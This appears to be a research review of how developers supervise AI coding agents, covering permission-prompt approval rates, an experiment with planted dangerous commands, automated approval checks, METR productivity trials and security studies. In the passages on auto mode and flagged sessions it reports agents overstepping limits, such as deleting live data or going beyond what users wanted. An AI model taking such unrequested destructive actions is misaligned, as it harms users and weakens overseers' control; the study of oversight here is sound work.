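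Nearly all respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. We can infer little from this about how well they check, because most used AI several times a day and even an excellent reviewer would eventually miss a bug, as happens with code written by people. A more informative finding is that people who said they read the code more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). However, both answers were self-reported, and people who consider themselves careful may also remember fewer of their mistakes.

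### When developers accept code, as seen by observers

How developers check an agent's code seems to depend a great deal on how well they know the area they're working in. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents on tasks they chose themselves. Nine worked in areas they knew well and carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour instead, and two stopped the agent from installing software packages they didn't want.

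That is a reasonable substitute for reading code they can't judge, but it means developers scrutinize the code least where they are least able to notice a mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes the same habit, based on interviews with 17 developers. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A survey would count him as someone who reads everything, even though he may not have known Go well enough to spot mistakes.

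Developers also accept code because it appears to work. Several of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that an agent had followed a plan they had approved. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build a small web application. Three read every generated file before running anything, while two judged the work almost entirely by how the application looked and behaved. When the researchers asked each developer partway through to explain, fix or change part of the application, those two couldn't find the relevant code. Two others had typed very little but found the code quickly because their team's written instructions had made the agent organise it in a familiar way.

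Doubt doesn't always stop people from accepting code either. One of the 14 developers kept output he was unsure about because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. He planned to fix any bugs later.

Some developers ask the agent to do the checking. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves. One of them passed 112 of the 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Four others passed almost as many on average and explained their work well. They rarely opened the source files either, but they spent about a quarter of the session watching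 the agent work and often tried out the application. This is only weak evidence, from ten people, that close supervision can sometimes replace reading the code. The researchers also supplied a good set of tests, which developers at work often have to write or get from the agent.

Checking can begin before there is any code to read. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise agents and divided the work into seven stages, only one of which is review. They also found, from online discussions, that developers were putting more of their effort into planning, handing some supervision to other agents and saving repeated corrections as standing instructions. A survey that asks only about reading code will miss this work. But people in all of these studies knew that researchers were watching, and they may check less when they're alone.

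Hardly any of this research measures whether the checks catch mistakes. A partial exception is *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that Wu also led. In it, 76 people, most of them recruited from university courses, had 25 minutes for a programming task and labeled recordings of their own work. The 62 who used AI ran their code more often than the others and spent more of their steps evaluating suggestions, but fewer reading. The groups weren't randomly assigned, since the people without AI were those who rarely used it, so AI may not be the reason for these differences. Of the 32 AI users who completed every part of the task, 22 still had at least one mistake in their work at the end, though time was short and many of the participants were students.

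## Claude Code permission prompts: what users approve and what they miss

Most of the coding-agent users in Wu and colleagues' survey said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. In Anthropic's usage records for Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate is weak evidence of how much attention they pay. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands provides stronger evidence, since people approved about six in seven of those commands.

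### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user stops it.

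Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. An engineer whose agent is fixing the double-charging bug might ignore its first dozen commands, then stop it when it starts rewriting the order page. That is a reasonable way to supervise a tool she knows well. There is also little to supervise in most turns, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

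Experienced users may instead have stopped paying attention to individual actions, and the extra interruptions may not make up for it. In manual mode, a user can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt. Interruptions could rise simply because, with the prompts off, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent mid-task.

Anthropic's figures count interruptions but not rejected prompts, so they can't show whether experienced users step in more or less often overall. Suppose a user sees five prompts per turn (a number invented for illustration) and has a 3% chance of rejecting each one. She will reject at least one prompt in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵), and she will also interrupt some turns. If she then turns the prompts off and interrupts 9% of turns, she steps in less often than before, even though her interruptions have nearly doubled.

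Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Anthropic offers two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Claude Code also started everyone in manual mode at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people eventually changing the setting.

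There may also be a selection effect. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have approved more automatically from their first week, in which case the average would rise with experience even if nobody changed their behavior.

Many of these users are plausibly following a strategy, but the records don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

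### Checking after the agent stops

Interruption rates leave out the checking that people do after a turn ends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted about 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Most of the visible supervision therefore came after the agent had acted. Users can still undo a bad edit then, but it is too late to stop a command that has deleted customers' orders.

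Frequent pushback doesn't mean that people read the code carefully, either. Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code as in other sessions. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in this almost entirely agent-written code, compared with 0.12 in code people wrote entirely themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the gap would make sense if people mostly react to visible failures such as crashes, since a security hole usually doesn't stop a program from working.

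Baumann and colleagues are at Stanford, so their data is a useful check on Anthropic's, although about 69% of it comes from Claude Code. People who volunteer to publish their sessions are probably not typical users, and a language model labelled the pushback.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

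Permission prompts mainly cover the part of the work that people have handed over to the agent. An engineer building software for a shop may care a great deal that it never charges a customer twice, but have no opinion about the agent's next command.

The same analysis found that people who seemed to know more about a task got better results. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise at the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a novice. Novice sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to achieve the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code.

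When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Knowing how to program seemed to matter less than knowing the subject. In sessions that changed code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

Experts also delegated more. Each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. This somewhat supports the strategy reading, because it suggests people can hand over more work and still get good results if they understand the task.

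But the measures of expertise and success overlap. Claude's rating of expertise depends partly on what users ask it to verify and whether they correct it. A user who asks for tests will look more expert, and if the tests pass, the session is more likely to count as a verified success. Comparing sessions of similar type and value, as Anthropic did, doesn't remove this overlap. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

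### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%. The agent may have improved, users may have become less attentive, or the mix of users may have changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures in the same way.

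A 97% approval rate can come from careful review or from rubber-stamping. For example, two developers, Ana and Ben, might each see 1,000 prompts, five of them for commands that would do real damage. Ana reads every prompt and rejects the five dangerous commands, along with 25 harmless ones that aren't what she wanted. Ben doesn't read the commands. He approves all five dangerous ones and rejects 30 harmless ones because he has changed his mind about the task.

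| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands rejected | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless commands rejected | 25 of 995 | 30 of 995 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A reviewer who made no mistakes and rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.5% of these prompts, which is higher than either of them.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that takes over approvals from the user in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. The rate was this high because most of the requests were harmless, not because of fatigue, which doesn't affect software.

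Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to Claude Code's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. Users evidently don't approve everything they are shown. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it covers decisions that people mostly make themselves.

However, users who reject a plan often want it revised, not abandoned. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can choose "No, keep planning" instead of approving a plan and tell Claude what to change. If Anthropic counts these answers as rejections, a 39% rejection rate is about what one would see if users eventually approved every plan, after an average of 1.6 drafts (1 ÷ 0.61). Sending a plan back doesn't prove independent judgement either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that 50 data analysts went along with a coding agent's randomly assigned preference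 in 86% of their analytical decisions.

Users' settings suggest that many people don't want to judge commands one by one, and are better evidence of this than the 97% figure. As of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule approving some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) in advance. Many of these rules were extremely broad. For instance, approving everything that starts with "python" lets the agent run almost any program it writes. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

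Some of these people may have been working in an isolated environment, where skipping the prompts is fairly safe. But the 97% excludes every action that users had approved in advance. The remaining prompts are probably for less routine commands and come disproportionately from people who chose to keep them or never got round to removing them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In Anthropic's experiment, each of the 1,053 testers saw one planted dangerous command among their permission prompts, without knowing what the study was measuring. The experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode's automated check would block.

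The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. With a sample this large, chance would typically shift either figure by about two percentage points.

People also got worse at stopping the dangerous commands as their sessions went on. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits older research on security warnings, which, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), shows that repeated exposure can reduce attention.

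Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" can't be the main explanation for these results. Perhaps testers brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Some may have read the command without understanding it. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on permission prompts found that displaying a request didn't ensure that users understood it.

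The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Testers who approve everything quickly will tend to see more prompts, so the late group could include more people who were careless from the start. Choosing the timing of the dangerous command at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

The most important missing number is how often testers rejected safe commands. Real users reject about 3% of prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. If testers also rejected about 3% of safe commands, then a 5% rejection rate for dangerous ones late in a session would mean they could barely tell the two apart. If they almost never rejected safe commands, the 5% would at least mean they were detecting some of the dangerous ones.

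### How much a person adds to the automated check

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped six that the check would have allowed. Testers stopped 143 commands in all, so they and the check must both have stopped the other 137, which leaves 110 that neither stopped.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
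| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person alone stopped 13.6% and the check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person to the check raises the share by about 0.6 percentage points.

Testers and the check also tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the cases were independent. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so the cases may not have been independent, and one obscure command shown to many testers could account for much of the overlap.

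The overlap makes little difference to the total, though. Even if testers had stopped 16 of the commands that the check missed, they would have added only 1.5 points. Testers add so little mainly because they stopped so few commands of any kind.

Some commands are hard for anyone to judge from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is in that script. Reading the prompt more slowly doesn't help unless the user also opens the script. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, some of which are also among the 31. These counts can't show how often either problem occurs, because people don't file reports when things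 go well.

The 0.6-point figure also holds only if people would behave the same way with the check running. They might pay even less attention if they knew software was checking too, or they might do better if the check handled routine commands and passed on only the doubtful ones.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players know they are looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed about one threat in three, compared with the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed. The two settings differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause, but people probably do better when they expect danger and see it often.

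That vigilance also led players to block safe commands. They blocked a harmless command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time, and only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. In Anthropic's March tests on its employees' real work, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

### How far to trust the result

The testers' own code wasn't at risk, so approving a destructive command could be sensible if they just wanted to finish the task and get paid. It's also unclear how similar the testers were to working developers. A chart from Anthropic's announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, calls them "paid developers", while the announcement's text calls them "paid professional testers".

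Anthropic used the result to justify changing its own product, and it stands to gain if people let agents run for longer. It reports that business customers in auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest users may have adopted the mode first.

The commands were probably easy for software to catch, because they were plainly dangerous and unrelated to what the tester wanted. Real mistakes can be harder to classify. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Users can help most with these cases because they know what they meant, but the experiment didn't test any.

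Even so, these problems can't easily explain such a large gap. To match a check that catches 83% of dangerous actions, developers at work would have to catch them about six times as often as the testers did. A careful engineer working on a live payment system might manage that, but the average user seems unlikely to, given how many have pre-approved almost any command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People working on live systems may prefer manual approval because mistakes there have serious consequences. Another limitation is that an AI model graded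 the sessions.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the check catches more than a typical user does, but it doesn't establish that the check catches more than a careful user does. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who manually approve every action carefully.

### What changed when auto mode became the default

Anthropic began the switch to auto mode on 14 August 2026, and it now applies on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data. Auto mode's check reviews most shell commands and internet requests, but generally not edits to files inside the project. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

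The change to auto mode means more scrutiny for some developers. Auto mode ignores very broad approval rules, so if a developer had pre-approved everything starting with "python", those commands are now checked. A developer who used to read every prompt gets less scrutiny unless she switches back to manual mode.

But people who had already chosen a default, including some who bypass permissions, generally keep it unless they accept an offer to switch. The new default therefore mainly affects people who had never changed the setting, many of them probably new users. In February's records, new users approved at least some actions by hand in about 80% of sessions, and many moved to automatic approval only after weeks of watching what the agent did. People who start now can skip that stage. Nobody has yet measured whether approving commands by hand helps users learn when to step in.

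## METR's productivity experiments: what developers believe against what was measured

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has compared the time developers expect AI tools to save with measured working times. In its first trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. People who misjudge how much a tool helps them may also misjudge when to rely on it. But these developers were quite sceptical of the code the AI wrote, so the trial is better evidence that people misjudge the time AI saves than that they trust bad output.

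### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and AI was allowed on 136 of them. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025.

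Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut those 100 minutes to 76, and afterward they estimated that it had cut them to 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted 61 and 62 minutes, respectively.

The slowdown mostly no longer applies, because the tools have improved a great deal. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. The projects were old and averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI seemed to slow developers down most on the kinds of task they knew best. The gap between what developers believe and what is measured may outlast the slowdown, because people can also misjudge how much a good tool helps them.

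The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would lengthen or shorten them. Their time estimates for individual tasks had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

The developers would have had trouble noticing the slowdown. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, and the average developer completed only about eight tasks with AI and seven without, some taking minutes and others hours. A 19% difference is easy to miss amid that much variation. But this doesn't explain why they were so confident that AI had sped them up. They may have kept the opinion they started with. Some also found working with AI less effortful, and easier work can feel faster, though Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether developers were trading speed for ease.

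### Doubtful about the code, optimistic about the time

AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it, so developers who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it, and the two sets of tasks should then have taken about the same time. Instead, developers used AI in about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled screen recordings. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism led developers to overuse it. This is the trial's best evidence linking beliefs about speed to reliance, although a developer who uses a slower tool because it is more pleasant, or to learn it, isn't making a mistake.

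The link between developers' beliefs about their productivity and their trust in the AI's output is much weaker. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, compared with a quarter of respondents in Latif and colleagues' survey. All the METR developers said they had to modify the code, and 56% often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and wrote the code himself.

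The checks seem to have worked reasonably well. With and without AI, the pull requests were of similar quality and developers spent about as long on corrections after code review. The developers had good reasons to be careful, because their reviewers were demanding and their own names were on the work.

In the recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or roughly 11 minutes of a 119-minute task. That time alone can't explain the slowdown, especially as AI also reduced the time they spent writing code. A less careful developer might have finished sooner and let more mistakes through.

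### The follow-up, and developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) but called them unreliable. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

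| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

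In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other eight. Across all ten, AI saves six hours out of 40, or 15%. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

METR (2026) therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true benefit. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that. If they can't, the tasks they left out may not be the ones where AI saves the most time. Still, METR is probably right that its estimates understate the benefit. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and developers are much less likely to be mistaken about a difference that large than about one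 of 19%.

Other problems make the numbers harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part regardless of their views on AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this partly on conversations with developers and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

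The refusals are good evidence that developers rely on AI, because they gave up paid work on projects of their own choosing, but poor evidence that they trust it. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. This is a complaint about effort, and someone who feels this way could still read every line the AI writes. Someone who depends on a tool this much may be less willing to put it aside when it performs badly, but the trial didn't test that.

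### Working faster and producing more value

METR also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because AI changes which tasks people do as well as how long they take.

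An example from METR (2026) shows how this works. An engineer has an eight-hour day, which she divides equally between writing documents and preparing pull requests. A document always takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Without AI, she completes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and with it she completes four of each. There are three ways to measure her gain:

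- Her old workload would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, so she is 1.67 times as fast on her old tasks.
- Her new workload would have taken 24 hours by hand (four for the documents and 20 for the pull requests), so she is three times as fast on her new tasks.
- The value of her day depends on how much she needs each kind of work. In the example, value is the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, which rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, or 2.24 times.

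The engineer could truthfully report that she works three times as fast and produces about twice as much value. The survey's medians are close to these numbers, so the gap between them doesn't mean respondents were confused. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard that the project barely needs. These tasks can raise the speed figure a lot while adding little value.

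*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering, in which the gain is smallest on old tasks and largest on new ones. The ordering assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. It could fail to hold for developers like those in the 2025 trial, who might move their time towards tasks where AI only seems to save time.

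Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed activity records from 718 firms. They found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, code review became a bottleneck.

### How far to believe the survey

A median gain in value of up to 2x is plausible for early 2026, but the survey can't confirm it. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Answers also depended on how the question was worded. METR intended two of its questions to match, so someone who said last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also have said they would have produced half as much value without it. The answers to the two questions differed noticeably.

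METR examined the seven people who gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could check public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. It had doubts about another two and too little information about two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

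Self-reports can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to an annual survey by the software company Atlassian. The tools improved over that time, so the real savings probably haven't fallen that much. Developers may have got used to AI and stopped counting the time it saves them, or a different mix of people may have answered.

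METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth. Its other possible explanations are that they overcorrected, do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more.

That explanation is reasonable, but it is also flattering to METR, and the survey can't distinguish it from overcorrection because both would lead people who know about the trial to give lower answers. Only measuring the staff's actual gains would show which answers were most accurate. A fifth possibility is that METR's staff were much more likely to respond than strangers were. If the strangers who replied were mostly enthusiasts, the staff would look pessimistic even if they had never heard of the trial. METR could test this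 by comparing its staff with their professional contacts, who also responded at a high rate.

Even if knowing about the trial improves people's estimates, it may not change what they do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

There has been no newer trial of this kind, so beliefs about current tools are largely unchecked. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times on average in informal polls in October 2026. Most of the METR team assessing the company judged that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. The first figure is about how fast staff work and the second is about how fast the models improve, so the difference between them doesn't show that the staff were wrong.

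### Whether people know when their code is insecure

Security experiments test trust more directly, because they compare what people believe about their code with whether it is safe. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model (a predecessor of today's coding agent of the same name), and 14 to work without AI.

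The AI group wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 12 of the 33 people with AI wrote code that would let an attacker insert commands, compared with one of the 14 without it. Yet on every task, the AI group gave its own answers a higher average security rating than the other group gave its own. One participant tested whether the AI's code worked, then submitted it without checking whether it was secure.

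People who wrote insecure code also trusted the assistant more. On a task about restricting access to files, trust averaged 4.0 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. Calibrated trust would show the opposite pattern, but very few people in the AI group wrote secure answers, and on another task the average trust among those with secure answers came from one person.

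The main result is less certain than its fame suggests. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and other differences, the overall effect of AI on security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). About 85% of the participants were students, and the AI model they used is four years old.

Newer experiments haven't reproduced the harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers, most of them freelancers, built part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Average security scores out of 5 were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Programming experience did improve security.

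The finding of overconfidence has held up better, though it may have little to do with AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers completed one security task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. None of the solutions was fully secure, but only three developers recognised this when they had used Copilot, and eight when they hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and part of it may come from the harder task, where less than half of the solutions written without Copilot worked, giving developers an obvious reason to doubt that their code was secure.

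Developers seem to overestimate the security of their code with or without AI, and nobody has firmly established that AI makes this worse. There is also some evidence that they don't adjust their trust to the stakes. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, participants trusted routine template code and security-critical code similarly.

Overconfidence matters because developers who are sure their code is safe see no reason to check it. Mousavi and colleagues told participants that security would be evaluated, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 unsafe encryption settings but did not fix most of the problems in the harder task.

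## Anthropic's staff: how engineers at an AI company use their own tool

Engineers at an AI company should know what their tool gets wrong, since they use it often and work with the people who trained it. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about Claude, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from the 28% they recalled for a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

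### What "fully delegate" meant

The survey question was too loose to show whether staff closely supervised all the work between the two figures. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff estimated the share of their work they could "currently fully delegate" by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The questionnaire doesn't define "fully delegate", and Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light oversight.

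Suppose two engineers each ship 10% of their work without reading what Claude wrote, skim another 40% and supervise the rest closely. If one thinks full delegation means no checking and the other allows for a quick skim, the first will choose 0–20% and the second 40–60%.

The question was also about what staff could hand over, not what they did, so it measures trust better than reliance. Anthropic thinks its staff set a high bar for full delegation, and the staff's written explanations support this. They described working back and forth with Claude and checking its output, especially on complex or high-stakes work.

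Anthropic also asked its staff how much they expected to be able to delegate fully by August 2026, but its article doesn't give their answers.

### What staff hand over and what they keep

The interviewees' most useful rule was to delegate work that is easy to check. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

The time it takes to check a result can matter more than how often the tool is right. In a hypothetical example, a task takes an engineer an hour by hand, or five minutes to describe to Claude. If checking the result takes ten minutes, delegating is worthwhile even if Claude fails half the time and she then has to do the task herself, because the average is 45 minutes (5 + 10 + half of 60). If checking takes 50 minutes, delegating isn't worthwhile even if Claude is right nine times out of ten, because the average is 61 minutes.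 She could also skip the check and finish in five minutes, so choosing tasks that are easy to check protects her only if she checks them.

Interviewees also delegated low-stakes work, such as throwaway code for debugging or research, and self-contained parts of larger projects. They mostly kept high-level design and decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation for themselves. One rarely used Claude for tasks that would take under ten minutes. Another often found it quicker to do a task than to explain the team's code to Claude.

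Staff also commonly delegated tasks because they found them tedious. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Delegating tedious work is sensible, but the tedium has nothing to do with whether the tool is reliable, and someone who finds a task boring may also find it boring to check the result.

Some staff gave Claude simple tasks in areas they didn't know well, while others used it only in areas where they could verify the output. The second group has the better argument when mistakes could do serious harm, because it takes some knowledge of an area to tell that a task is simple. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, and someone with less experience might have accepted it.

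Many interviewees delegated harder tasks as they gained experience. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually even for the daily commute, trusting that the app had considered every option.

### Whether using AI erodes the skill of checking it

Staff at Anthropic worry that they may lose the coding skills they need to supervise Claude if Claude does the coding. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision".

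Several interviewees thought they were losing knowledge by relying on AI. One said that debugging by hand had taught them how the system worked, because they had to read a lot of code that didn't help with the bug, and that Claude now goes straight to the problem, so they no longer do that reading. Another used to know a tool's settings by heart and now has to ask AI. A senior engineer felt safe because they mostly used Claude where they already knew what the right answer looked like, but they had learned this by programming "the hard way". Junior engineers may not get that practice, and some senior staff said juniors also came to them with fewer questions.

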